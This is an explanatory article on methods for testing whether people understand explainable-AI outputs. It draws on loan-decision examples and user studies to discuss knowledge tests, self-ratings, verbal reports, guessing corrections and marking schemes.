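# Testing whether people understand explainable AI: knowledge tests, verbal reports and how to combine them

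## What it can mean to understand an AI explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that tell people how an AI system works or why it gave a particular output. The need for these methods grew with machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a system can be accurate even when its builders struggle to say how it reaches its outputs. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, trace the growth of the field to the use of these systems in areas such as finance and health care. US law also requires a bank that refuses a loan to give the customer a clear reason, and European data protection law encourages similar explanations.

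An explanation succeeds if it helps somebody understand something better, but researchers often don't check whether it does. Longo and colleagues cite a survey of 127 research works on counterfactuals, a popular type of explanation, of which only 36 included any evaluation with people. Researchers who do run user studies face a difficulty before they write the first question, because "understand" covers several achievements, and a participant can manage one while failing at another.

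### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications from 0 to 100 and lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £12,000 scores 35, and the bank turns her down. (The numbers are illustrative.)

A *feature attribution* shows how much each input, or feature, contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing attributions. SHAP starts from the average score across applicants. It then divides the difference between that average and this applicant's score among her features, so the contributions add up exactly to the difference. If the average is 55, her chart might show −18 for income, −6 for existing debts and +4 for payment history, which gives her score of 35 (55 − 18 − 6 + 4).

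A *rule* states a condition and what follows from it: if income is below £45,000 and debts are above £10,000, refuse. Some AI systems consist of such rules. For others, researchers extract rules from a model nobody can read directly, and these rules only approximate the model.

A *counterfactual* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of an applicant earning £30,000 who is told, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." They added that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one. The applicant here, for instance, could also get her loan by paying off £2,000 of debt. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts such advice with the explanation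 "CreditScore was too low", which gives the reason for the refusal but no course of action. According to the same review, the advice holds only if the bank has not changed its model by the time she reapplies.

The attribution shows her that income hurt her most, but not how much more income would be enough. She can learn of a sufficient change from the counterfactual, though it doesn't show which feature weighed most in the refusal. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews about a similar credit decision with nine people who had no training in machine learning. Four of them took the sign and size of a feature's contribution as a guide to which way the feature should move. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual must have been the most important ones for the original score. Either inference can be wrong. For example, a model's score can rise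 and then fall as a feature increases, so a negative contribution at today's value doesn't show what would happen at a higher one.

### The explanation, the output and the model

Part of what went wrong in those interviews is that "understanding" had more than one possible object. A participant may understand the explanation on the screen, the single output that it accounts for, or the model that produces all the outputs. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, summarise a talk in which Timo Speith described a review of 160 publications. Between them they proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI, and Speith urged researchers to be clearer about which of these objects they are measuring. (Anyone reading the literature will also meet two Latin terms, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025) sets out: the *explanandum*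 is the thing to be explained, usually a model or one of its decisions, and the *explanans* is what the user gets to see.)

In the loan example, a question about the explanation might be "According to the chart, which factor lowered the score most?" Anyone who can read a bar chart can answer it. A question about the output goes further, such as "If this applicant's income rose and everything else stayed the same, would the score go up or down?" A question about the model might be "Is income the most important factor for all applicants?" The chart can't answer this because it shows only how each factor contributed to one applicant's score.

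Xuan and colleagues put similar questions to 316 people online and let them answer "cannot tell from this explanation" to any question. Among the 54 people who saw a feature attribution with only a brief note about it, 67.6% of answers were correct when the chart contained the information, compared with 28.7% when it did not and "cannot tell" was the right response. Some of that gap may come from habit, since people taking a test tend to assume that each question has an answer. But the gap is very large, and a study with only the easier kind of question would have reported that participants mostly understood.

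Someone who fully understands an explanation may still not understand the model. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compared rules with weighted features, fixed the agreement between each explanation and the AI at 90%. A participant who applied such an explanation perfectly would still predict the AI's output incorrectly in about one case in ten.

### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding by type instead of by object. *Comprehension*, or knowing that, is a grasp of facts, concepts and their connections that a person can put into words. *Enabledness*, or knowing how, is being able to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep, with no sharp line between shallow and deep. One of the paper's examples is English grammar. A native speaker chooses correctly between "I read" and "I am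 reading" but may be unable to explain the choice, while a student who has learned the rule from a book may be able to explain it but stumble in conversation.

They also work through an example of a loan application. The client knows how to read counterfactuals but nothing about how banks decide. Filling in the application form gives her some comprehension, because she can guess that the decision depends on the information she enters. After her application is refused, she questions the system about her income, the loan amount and the term. She learns that the inputs may depend on one another, and that small changes to several of them may achieve more than a large change to one. By trying further changes, she learns to predict the decision and so can work out which loans she could get.

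To test comprehension, a researcher would ask the client to state which information the system uses, whether the inputs act separately and what mainly led to the refusal. To test enabledness, the researcher would set a task, such as predicting the decision on new applications or changing a refused application until the system approves it. Applications similar to those the client practised on would test shallow enabledness, and applications from an unfamiliar kind of borrower would test deep enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest using a task and a questionnaire together, reasoning that someone who completes the task but cannot say how probably has shallower comprehension.

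They doubt that comprehension and enabledness are ever completely separate, since deep enabledness seems to need at least some comprehension. Their argument is mainly conceptual; they also cite neurological evidence from research on language production, but they ran no study. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, though on topics other than AI systems. In their study, 277 people chatted with a language model about a board game, black holes or the human sleep cycle. The participants then judged 14 statements as correct or incorrect (comprehension) and answered five multiple-choice questions about applied situations (enabledness). They got about 75% of the statements right, and between 67% and 70% of the applied questions, depending on how the researchers had instructed the model.

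On the sleep topic, pure guessing would earn half the marks for the statements but only about 30% for the applied questions. The lower score on the applied questions may therefore reflect just as much learning, and it doesn't show that these people knew more than they could use. It is also unclear how much "knowing how" a multiple-choice item captures. Choosing which sleep stages suffer when someone sleeps five hours a night is an application of knowledge, but it differs from carrying out a task.

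### Understanding as a set of abilities

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes understanding through what a person can do with respect to an AI system, and sets aside the question of what understanding ultimately is. Speith, Crook and colleagues draw on philosophy, psychology, education and computer science to identify six clusters of abilities. They use a hiring system as their running example, but the clusters also apply to the loan example.

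| Ability | A task that would give evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Say what the score of 35 and the bars in the chart stand for |
| Assessing | Pick out which of several refusals rest on unacceptable grounds |
| Predicting | Say whether the system will approve each of a set of new applications |
| Intervening | Change a refused application so that the system approves it |
| Explaining | Account for the refusal in one's own words |
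| Designing | Specify a scoring system that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness |

The abilities tend to become more demanding down the list, except that Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. The order is loose, since someone who knows little about lending might explain correctly how the system reached a refusal and still be unable to assess whether the refusal was reasonable. The most demanding ability is also not always the one worth testing. The applicant needs to assess the decision if she suspects discrimination, and to intervene if she wants to try again next year. She isn't expected to design anything, and Speith and colleagues know of no study that has tested designing with participants. They cite existing tasks for the other clusters. In one study, which tested assessing, participants chose between equally accurate classifiers that relied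 on different strategies. In another, participants worked out what a decision tree would output for a given input and which values would have to change to alter the result.

The table also shows that a common way of testing understanding covers only part of it. Many studies use *forward simulation*, in which participants predict what the AI will output for new cases, and some define understanding as success at this task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study with 200 participants, defines it as how accurately people predicted the AI's decisions from the explanations after a training phase. It found that less correct explanations could impair those predictions, though not at every level of correctness. Speith and colleagues would call the ability tested here predicting. Buschmeier and colleagues would classify it as enabledness, as they do for the experiment in *Measuring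 User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin and colleagues, 2024), which found better model understanding after a dialogue than after a static explanation. A person might do well on such a prediction test just by noticing that the AI usually refuses people with low incomes. Speith and colleagues accept that prediction does not require knowing how inputs cause outputs, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of the rest of understanding.

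The abilities account faces two objections. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, writing about the related idea of interpretability, argued that abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than what it consists in. Someone might understand the refusal but lack the words to explain it. Speith and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that they want a concept that studies can use, not a general definition of understanding. The second objection is that participants can show the abilities without understanding, by repeating an explanation they were given or by guessing correctly. Lucky guesses are a serious problem when the only possible outputs are approve and refuse. Speith and colleagues respond by asking for the explanation in different words and for predictions across a range of cases. That seems to me the right way to design the test, but it makes the test longer, and the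 designer must still decide how much rewording is enough.

### Three kinds of evidence

Whichever account a researcher adopts, the evidence comes in three kinds. A *knowledge test* is a set of questions about the AI system or its explanation, with answers that the researcher scores as right or wrong, or by a marking scheme. In the loan example, a question might be "The applicant's income rises to £45,000 and nothing else changes. Will the system approve the loan?" A *self-rating* is the participant's own judgement of how well they understood, usually on a numbered scale. Participants might rate the statement "I understand why the system refused this application" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A *verbal report* is what participants say or write in their own words about their thinking, during or after a task. The researcher might ask, "Tell me why you think the system refused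 this application, and how you worked that out."

A questionnaire can be a knowledge test or a self-rating, and the name doesn't show which. Fichtel and colleagues gave their participants five questionnaires. One contained the statement "I can explain the sleep stages of a sleep cycle", and another "A complete sleep cycle lasts about 60 minutes". Both ask for agreement or disagreement, but only the second has a correct answer. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses single-choice questions to test knowledge of how the model works and a separate survey to measure trust, satisfaction and other perceptions. The distinction is less clear in other studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists both kinds of measure under "understanding". Some are self-ratings, such as "This explanation helps me completely understand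 why the AI system made the prediction". Another is a measured error, the difference between the importance a model gives to each feature and the importance participants believe it gives. When a paper reports that an explanation "improved understanding", readers therefore need to check the wording of the items first.

Researchers disagree about how to use self-ratings. Speith and colleagues rule them out as a measure of understanding because a rating cannot separate the sense of having understood from the ability itself. Stumpf and colleagues recommend collecting both ratings and test answers, since comparing them shows whether people judge their own understanding accurately. These positions are compatible as long as ratings don't replace tests. A rating is evidence of *metacognition*, a person's awareness and judgement of their own thinking, and it can change even when the explanation stays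 the same. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which participants rated their understanding lower after taking a test.

Verbal reports, by contrast, are useful because they can show how someone reached an answer. Xuan and colleagues asked their interviewees to explain each response, and one said that on-time payment had affected the result most because it had "the steepest curve". The curve showed how the score would change if that one feature varied, not how much the feature had contributed to the current score. A tick-box question would have recorded the participant's choice but not this reasoning. Participants may also mention things that the test questions don't cover, including those in the six facets of understanding, an education framework that includes empathy and self-knowledge.

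Whether an answer counts as a verbal report depends partly on how the researcher analyses it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) asked participants after each task to "explain what the agent did and why", then labelled segments of their answers, for example where they mentioned a formula or said where the agent had gone wrong. It used the number of labelled segments as a score for depth of understanding. If the researchers had marked the same answers against a list of correct points, they would have had a knowledge test with open questions. Counting segments rewards people who say more, and it does not by itself show that what they said was true.

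*Triangulation* means studying the same question with two or more methods that have different weaknesses, then comparing the results. In the loan study, a researcher might compare each applicant's test answers with the applicant's explanation of how they reached them, and look closely at the cases where the two disagree.

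## Writing a knowledge test and reading its scores

A knowledge test starts from a list of what participants need to understand. For the refused loan applicant, the list might have just three entries: which factors lowered her score, what change would get her the loan, and that the chart covers only her application. Each entry needs at least one question and preferably several, because people can get a single question wrong for reasons unrelated to understanding.

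Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) worked from such a list in *PatchLens*, which compared two browser tools that teach beginners how a language model produces text. Their own tool, PatchLens, lets users inspect and alter the model's intermediate steps, while Transformer Explainer is an interactive guide to the model's architecture. They set nine learning objectives, such as telling a confident model apart from a correct one, and consulted two instructors. They then wrote thirteen multiple-choice questions on material that either tool could teach. However, all four answer options for one question mentioned the model's "weights", a word that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial, so PatchLens users could have understood the idea without recognising it in the options. PatchLens users answered 1.22 fewer questions correctly on average than the other group, and this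 question accounted for about a quarter of the difference. The researchers noticed the problem only after the study. Checking every question and option against what each group will see is tedious, but it can prevent this kind of bias.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the whole test and marking scheme from *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, so the test is a good one to learn from. It covers FairAware, a dashboard that shows whether a job-matching algorithm treats groups of job seekers fairly. The dashboard reports four fairness metrics and combines them into an overall score, using weights that the user can change. One metric, the *impact ratio*, is the rate at which a group receives vacancy suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Because the test measures understanding of a fairness dashboard, its scores don't apply to explanations of single decisions,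 such as the loan refusal, though its methods do.

### Fact, simulation and articulation questions

Verheyden and colleagues took three types of question from earlier XAI studies. A *fact question* tests whether participants have taken in a term or a piece of information, such as what the applicant's score of 35 stands for. In a *simulation question*, they work out what the system will do, such as whether the bank will lend if the applicant pays off £2,000 of debt. In an *articulation question*, they explain something in their own words, such as why the system refused her. The FairAware test has nine questions, worth 12.5 points in total.

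| What participants had to do | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what an impact ratio of 0.75 means | Fact | 1 |
| Define impact ratio and another metric, consistency, in their own words | Fact | 1 |
| Explain what a fairness score of 78% means and where it comes from | Articulation | 2 |
| Match two fairness scores to the sets of weights that produced them | Simulation | 2 |
| Explain those matches | Articulation | 2 |
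| Predict how the fairness score changes when one metric gets much worse | Simulation | 1 |
| Say which attributes a change would affect, using a causal graph | Simulation | 1 |
| Name the attribute it would affect most | Simulation | 0.5 |
| Argue whether several metrics are better than one | Articulation | 2 |

Fact questions carry 16% of the points, simulation questions 36% and articulation questions 48%. Questions that involve the overall fairness score carry 72% of the points, because that score is the dashboard's central idea. A designer can do the same calculation for any draft test to check whether the points match the list of things people should understand.

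*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, describes the main forms of simulation question. In the loan example, participants might pick which of four applicants will score highest, change an application until the system approves it, say whether more income raises or lowers the score, or predict when the system will make a mistake. The survey repeats an older argument that predicting the output is a fair test only if the model is simple enough for a person to follow. For a complicated model, it makes more sense to ask which inputs matter or what a single change would do.

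A researcher learns little from a simulation question that people can answer with common sense. Most people would guess that a low income counts against a loan applicant, even without an explanation. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* avoids this problem by using a model of bicycle rentals that was deliberately trained on too little data. The model made odd predictions, such as more rentals in strong wind, and an answer was correct if it matched the model's prediction, even when that prediction was unrealistic. Another safeguard is a control group that sees no explanation. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) used one in a study of 271 people, who learned how a system picks a restaurant for five friends based on their ratings. The control group saw only the ratings and the system's earlier choices, and predicted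 its choice correctly 73% of the time. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall test scores. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the explanations for what people had learned from the examples.

A test can offer both "You can't tell from this explanation" and "I don't know" as answer options, as long as the wording keeps them distinct. The first is a judgement about the explanation and can be the right answer, as it was for some of the questions that Xuan and colleagues asked, whereas "I don't know" describes the respondent's own knowledge and never earns a point.

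### Guessing, recognising and recalling

Suppose someone knows the answers to 4 of 10 four-option questions and guesses the rest. On average a quarter of the six guesses will be right, so the expected score is 5.5. The usual correction is

R − W/(k − 1)

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options. For every lucky guess among k options there are on average k − 1 unlucky ones, so dividing the wrong answers by k − 1 estimates how many right answers came from luck. Here that is 4.5/3 = 1.5, and 5.5 − 1.5 = 4, the number the person knew. Blank answers and "I don't know" count as neither right nor wrong.

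When all questions have the same number of options and everyone answers all of them, the correction lowers the scores but leaves people in the same order. It matters more when the number of options varies. In the study by Waterschoot and colleagues, the error-detection questions had two options and the simulation questions had at least four. People without explanations got 82% of the error-detection questions and 73% of the simulation questions right. If the simulation questions had exactly four options, both scores become 64% after correction (82 − 18/1 and 73 − 27/3). Counterfactual questions, in which participants chose a change that would alter the recommendation, are still harder after correction, at 36% instead of 52%. In the bicycle study, average scores of about 48% on five-option questions and 33% on six-option questions become 35% and 20%.

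The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random, which is often untrue. If the person above could rule out two of the four options on each unknown question, three of the six guesses would be right. The raw score would be 7 and the corrected score 6, two points too high. If the same person instead had a misconception and got all six wrong, the corrected score would be 2, although the person knew 4. The correction therefore works better for group averages than for measuring how much one person knows.

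Besides guessing, people can get a multiple-choice question right by recognising an answer they couldn't have produced. Verheyden and colleagues checked this by asking about the impact ratio twice in a row, first with options and then as an open question. Before using the dashboard for the study's tasks, 40 of the 70 participants picked the right option. Of those 40, 16 then scored zero when they had to define the term themselves, even though the options were still in view. Some of the 16 had probably guessed the right option. Since 26 people chose one of the three wrong options, the formula suggests that about nine of the 40 guessed correctly. The rest of the 16 may have recognised the meaning without being able to put it into words, or may not have bothered to write much.

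The mismatch also ran the other way, since 11 of the 30 people who did not pick the right option gave a definition that earned full marks. They may have known that the ratio compares a group with the most favoured one but not what a value of 0.75 implies. Four participants wrote in the open question that they didn't know the term, but only one of them had chosen "I don't know" a moment earlier. Using both formats is therefore safer than relying on either alone, though the open questions need marking.

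### Marking schemes and pilots

A marking scheme lists in advance what earns points. For the question about the fairness score of 78%, an answer earns half a point for each of four statements: that the number indicates overall fairness, that higher is better, that it includes the values of the four metrics, and that it uses their weights. An answer loses half a point for incorrect information, but its total can't fall below zero.

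A participant might write, "It shows how fair the system is overall, higher is better, and it's the average of the four metrics." One scorer might accept "average" as incomplete but correct and award half a point for each of the three parts, or 1.5 in total. Another might mark "average" as incorrect, because the metrics can have different weights, and award 1. To check for such disagreements, two researchers independently scored 10% of the responses. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.73, which they considered substantial. One researcher then scored the rest.

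The scheme gives a fifth of the credit for defining consistency and impact ratio to anyone who mentions that they are fairness metrics, even though the question already states this. It helps to mark a few deliberately uninformative answers before the study to see whether any of them earn points.

A pilot with a few people from the intended audience shows which questions are too easy or too hard. A question that everyone gets right cannot show an improvement, and one that nobody gets right cannot separate people who understand a little from those who understand nothing. Verheyden and colleagues used a pilot to adjust the difficulty of their questions. A test meant for reuse is worth more work. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026), a study of how people come to understand a game, drew its questions from interviews and tried them on two samples of 157 and 134 people. After each round, it used factor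 analysis to find groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. The final questionnaire had 34 items, 31 of which measured understanding. Even after this much testing, a subscale with its own name may not measure something distinct. The questionnaire has one subscale for knowledge of the game's rules and another for knowledge of its strategy, but the study did not treat the two as separate outcomes.

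### What the FairAware scores showed

The 70 participants, 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers, completed a tutorial online, took the knowledge test, used the dashboard for three tasks lasting about 17 minutes in total, and then took the same test again. The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.041) but amounts to less than half a point out of 12.5. Some of it may come from seeing the same questions twice, which can't be ruled out because no group took both tests without using the dashboard. The first score also doesn't show what participants knew before the study, because they had already completed the tutorial.

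After the tasks, participants also rated their own understanding on four statements, such as whether the system was easy to follow. Verheyden and colleagues compared these self-ratings with the other measures using a rank correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated. Self-rated and tested understanding were only weakly related (ρ = 0.26). Self-ratings were more strongly related to how familiar people said they already were with fairness metrics (ρ = 0.51), but that familiarity was barely related to test scores (ρ = 0.20). The researchers concluded that people felt they understood the tool when it looked familiar.

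That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. With 70 people, a correlation of 0.26 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.47. Also, two of the four self-rating statements were about knowing how to use the system to get insights or advice, whereas most of the test was about metrics and weights. Lincroft and colleagues wrote one self-rating for each learning objective and had people answer them right after the test. Average self-rating and total score correlated at 0.44 and 0.52 in their two groups. People may judge their understanding more accurately when they are told exactly what they are judging.

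In the first task, participants chose an attribute, such as gender, and named the group that fared worst on it. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 were wrong and 14 gave unclear answers, mostly by naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). Those who succeeded tended to spend longer on the task and were somewhat younger. Neither test scores nor self-ratings predicted success, probably because the dashboard displays the worst-scoring groups openly, so a user can read off the answer without knowing what the metrics mean. If users will only ever need to identify the worst-off group, much of this knowledge test is irrelevant. If they will also choose the weights or defend a decision to colleagues, the task is too easy to show that they are ready.

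### The gap between ratings and scores

To find people whose self-ratings and test scores disagreed most, Verheyden and colleagues put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted:

(SU − 1)/6 − OU/12.5

SU is the average self-rating, from 1 to 7, and OU is the number of points on the second test. For example, a hypothetical participant with an average rating of 5.5 and a score of 5 points would have a rescaled rating of (5.5 − 1)/6 = 0.75 and a rescaled score of 5/12.5 = 0.40, so the gap would be 0.35. A positive gap suggests overconfidence, and a negative one suggests underconfidence.

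But a gap of zero does not mean that someone judged themselves correctly, because a person who ticks the middle of a seven-point scale is not claiming to have earned exactly half the points. A harder test would also lower everyone's score and make the whole sample look more overconfident. Lincroft and colleagues rescaled their ratings in a similar way, but only to display them, and warned against reading a middling rating as a claim of 50% accuracy. The formula works better for ranking participants to choose whose answers to read closely, which is how Verheyden and colleagues used it.

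They found that similar gaps had different causes. Two participants with high ratings and low scores had done well on the screening questions about HR but gave superficial answers. One, for example, explained their matches by writing "because it is very clear". Two others with the same pattern wrote fuller answers but misunderstood particular metrics, and said they weren't good with numbers or felt swamped by information. The first two might need a reason to try harder, and the other two might need a simpler display. Among participants with low ratings and high scores, some had lost points by hesitating to answer, and others complained of time pressure.

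Clicks and hovers on the dashboard did not predict test scores. Judging by the comments, this may be because some people hovered over an item out of curiosity and others because they were lost. People also did not always learn from the features they called helpful. The 28 who praised the page of definitions scored no better than the rest (45.0% against 45.3%). The 22 who named the main overview page as most helpful averaged 58.1%, against 39.3% for everyone else, perhaps because a person has to understand that page before finding it useful. Of the seven people who named the causal graph as most helpful, only two had used it for the task it was built for, and two others could not read it correctly in the test. Five participants who called the graph hard to interpret did read it correctly.

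### When explanations raise ratings but not scores

Unlike FairAware, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) included a version without explanations for comparison. In this experiment, 410 HR managers in Germany first saw a plain dashboard that ranked job applicants, then a second version that added one of three types of explanation: the important features behind each applicant's rank, "what if" counterfactuals, or the general criteria for the ranking. For each version, participants rated qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, and judged five factual statements with "yes", "no" or "you can't tell".

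Average ratings rose by between 0.2 and 0.3 points with each type of explanation, but the rise was statistically significant only among people who rated their own knowledge of AI as medium or high. Test scores mostly did not rise. They fell in every group when the ranking criteria were added, such as from 2.68 to 2.20 out of 5 among people with medium knowledge. Random guessing among three options would score 1.67 on average. Counterfactuals lowered the scores of people with low knowledge from 2.93 to 2.36 and did not significantly change the other groups' scores.

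The one large exception was people with high self-rated knowledge who saw the important features, whose score rose from 1.98 to 3.35. But their starting score was oddly low. The other two high-knowledge groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard, and Kalff and Simbeck warn of a possible bias. Some of the gain is therefore probably recovery from a score that was low by chance. Tiredness may have contributed to the falls in other groups, since everyone saw the plain dashboard first and nobody saw it twice. But it can't fully explain them, because scores did not fall significantly in any group that saw the important features.

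If Kalff and Simbeck had collected only ratings, they would have reported that all three explanations worked. Many studies collect only ratings. Rong and colleagues list the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, developed by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues, as an established way to measure how satisfied people are with an explanation. The scale is a reasonable choice for that purpose but a poor substitute for a knowledge test. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reproduces seven statements of this type, which participants rate from 1 to 7, including that the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail and seems complete. Another statement, that the participant now knows how the system works, is a self-rating of understanding.

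The experiment also shows why tests are so common. Everyone answers the same questions under the same marking rules, so researchers can compare groups, or the same people before and after an explanation. Five statements with fixed answers take almost no time to mark, even for 410 people. It is also hard to score well just by claiming to understand, as the participant who found the matches "very clear" shows. Open questions take longer, since someone has to read and mark each answer. Scores can be compared only within one test, so 43% on the FairAware questions may not show the same level of understanding as 43% on another set.

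### Reading the questions one at a time

People with nearly the same total score can understand different things. On the FairAware test, someone with full marks on every fact and simulation question and none for articulation would score 52%. This person can use the dashboard but cannot explain it. Someone with the opposite pattern would score 48%, and can explain the dashboard without being able to predict what it will do.

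In their report on the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing each question separately instead of only adding up correct answers. Citing the restaurant study, they note that questions differ in complexity and that participants' results vary from one question to the next. They also suggest asking people how confident they are in each answer.

Single questions are noisy. In the PatchLens study, three of the nine learning objectives accounted for nearly two thirds of the difference between the groups, which would be useful to know when improving the tool. But six of the objectives had only one question each, and there were only 61 participants, so Lincroft and colleagues reported the results for each objective without testing them for significance. Even the total score was imprecise for any one person. Its standard error of measurement, the typical distance between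 a person's score and the average they would get over many equivalent tests, was 1.53 questions. A participant who scored 8 out of 13 could plausibly have a true level anywhere from 5 to 11.

The main comparison used a statistical model of each answer, which allowed for differences in people's ability and in the difficulty of the questions. The model treated the thirteen questions as a sample of those that could have been asked. The estimate still favoured Transformer Explainer, but it was too uncertain to settle which tool taught more. A designer who wants to know whether applicants understand a particular idea, such as that the chart covers only their own case, should choose that idea before collecting data and write three or four questions about it.

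## What a correct answer leaves unknown

Several questions about one idea give a steadier result than a single question, but people can answer all of them correctly while following different rules. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan when an applicant's income is below £45,000 and their debts are above £10,000. One participant has learned this rule. A second thinks the system refuses anyone with a low income, and a third thinks it refuses anyone with large debts. If every applicant in the test has either a low income and large debts or a high income and small debts, all three participants will score 100%. The second will answer incorrectly only for an applicant with a low income and small debts, and the third only for one with a high income and large debts.

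A perfect score also doesn't show whether participants know how well they understand. One participant may be certain of every answer, while another believes most were lucky guesses.

### Good predictions, wrong rule

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues compared what 200 people could predict with what they could describe. They built the task from artificial curves so that common sense would not help. Each curve moved up and down at random across 200 points, and the researchers added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) somewhere along it. The random movement produced other peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not tell by eye which one counted. A coloured highlight, in the style of a feature attribution, marked the stretch on which the AI had supposedly based its decision. The researchers simulated the AI's decisions instead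 of using a real system, so that they would know the rule exactly.

The highlight showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves what to look for over 20 training predictions, each followed by the AI's answer. They then made 20 test predictions without feedback, described in writing the pattern they thought the AI used, and rated five statements about the explanations.

Each participant saw explanations at one of four levels of correctness (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%), meaning the share of the highlight that covered the added peak or valley. At 85%, the highlight was shifted sideways, so 15% of it covered a neighbouring stretch that had nothing to do with the decision.

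Two coders sorted the written descriptions independently. They agreed on 173 of the 200 and settled the rest by discussion. They counted a description as naming the rule if it mentioned local peaks or valleys. It counted as naming a wrong rule if it mentioned something else, such as the overall trend, and as naming no rule if the person reported no pattern or described only the highlighting.

| Correctness of explanations | People | Average share of predictions right | Named the rule | Named a wrong rule | Named no rule |
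|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people who saw the two least correct kinds of explanation learned very little. The difference in results between the 100% and 85% correct explanations was too uncertain to interpret. The average for fully correct explanations combines some people who predicted very well with many others who stayed close to guessing.

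Of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right. Someone guessing has about a 0.6% chance of doing that, so luck can't account for 23 such scores. But only about half of the 23 could name the rule.

| Fully correct explanations | At least 16 of 20 right | Fewer than 16 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the rule | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Named a wrong rule | 9 | 22 | 31 |
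| Named no rule | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 23 | 28 | 51 |

Of the 14 people who could name the rule, 12 could also use it. But 11 of the 23 good predictors described something else or nothing. Researchers using only the prediction test would have credited all 23 with understanding the AI, and researchers using only the written question would have missed those 11.

At 85% correctness, naming the rule was also a weaker sign of accurate prediction. Of the 17 people who named it, only 8 got at least 16 predictions right. The misplaced highlight may have misled people who knew what to look for. Baer and colleagues also point out that their coding was generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as naming the rule.

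### Lacking the rule or lacking the words

Baer and colleagues suggest that the nine people who predicted well but named a wrong rule learned to use the highlighting without forming an accurate picture of how the AI decides. These people may instead have followed a similar rule that usually gives the same answer. For example, a line rises as it enters a peak and falls as it enters a valley, so someone who watched only the start of the highlighted stretch might predict well and then write "upward trend", which would count as wrong.

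Or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, just as many native speakers use English tenses correctly but can't explain them. This is plausible here because the curves were abstract, their axes had no labels, and few people have practice describing such shapes.

The written answers are weak evidence for the first reading. Nine of the 11 named a definite feature that the AI did not use, whereas if people had simply been short of words, more of them might have written something vague or nothing at all. The evidence is weak because people who are asked for a pattern tend to supply one. Baer and colleagues accept that a single open question can't settle the matter, and recommend follow-up interviews or having participants think aloud.

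A designer can also learn more by writing better test questions. One option is to show participants several written rules and ask which one the AI follows. People who know the rule but can't put it into words should recognise it, though some who don't know it will pick it by luck or work it out from the list. A better option is to add cases on which the rival rules disagree, such as a curve that rises overall but has a valley in the highlighted stretch. Someone who correctly predicts Class B for several such curves is not relying on the overall trend, whatever they wrote. This only works for rival rules that the designer has thought of, and participants' own descriptions are a good source of these.

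Some ways of reaching a correct answer without understanding are hard to foresee. In Xuan and colleagues' interviews about credit decisions, one participant ranked the features by importance using curves that show how the score varies with each feature. The participant then checked the ranking against a feature attribution and wrongly took the apparent agreement as proof that such curves reveal importance. A ranking that matches the attribution earns full marks in a knowledge test, but the same method could give this participant the wrong ranking for the next applicant.

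How much this matters depends on what people will do with their understanding. An applicant deciding whether to apply again may need only a good prediction, but a bank employee who has to justify the refusal to her must know the actual rule and be able to put it into words.

### Ratings after the task

In the curve study, self-ratings were a poor guide to which people had not really understood. With fully correct explanations, the correlations between the five ratings and the number of correct predictions ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. At the other three levels of correctness, most were close to zero. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

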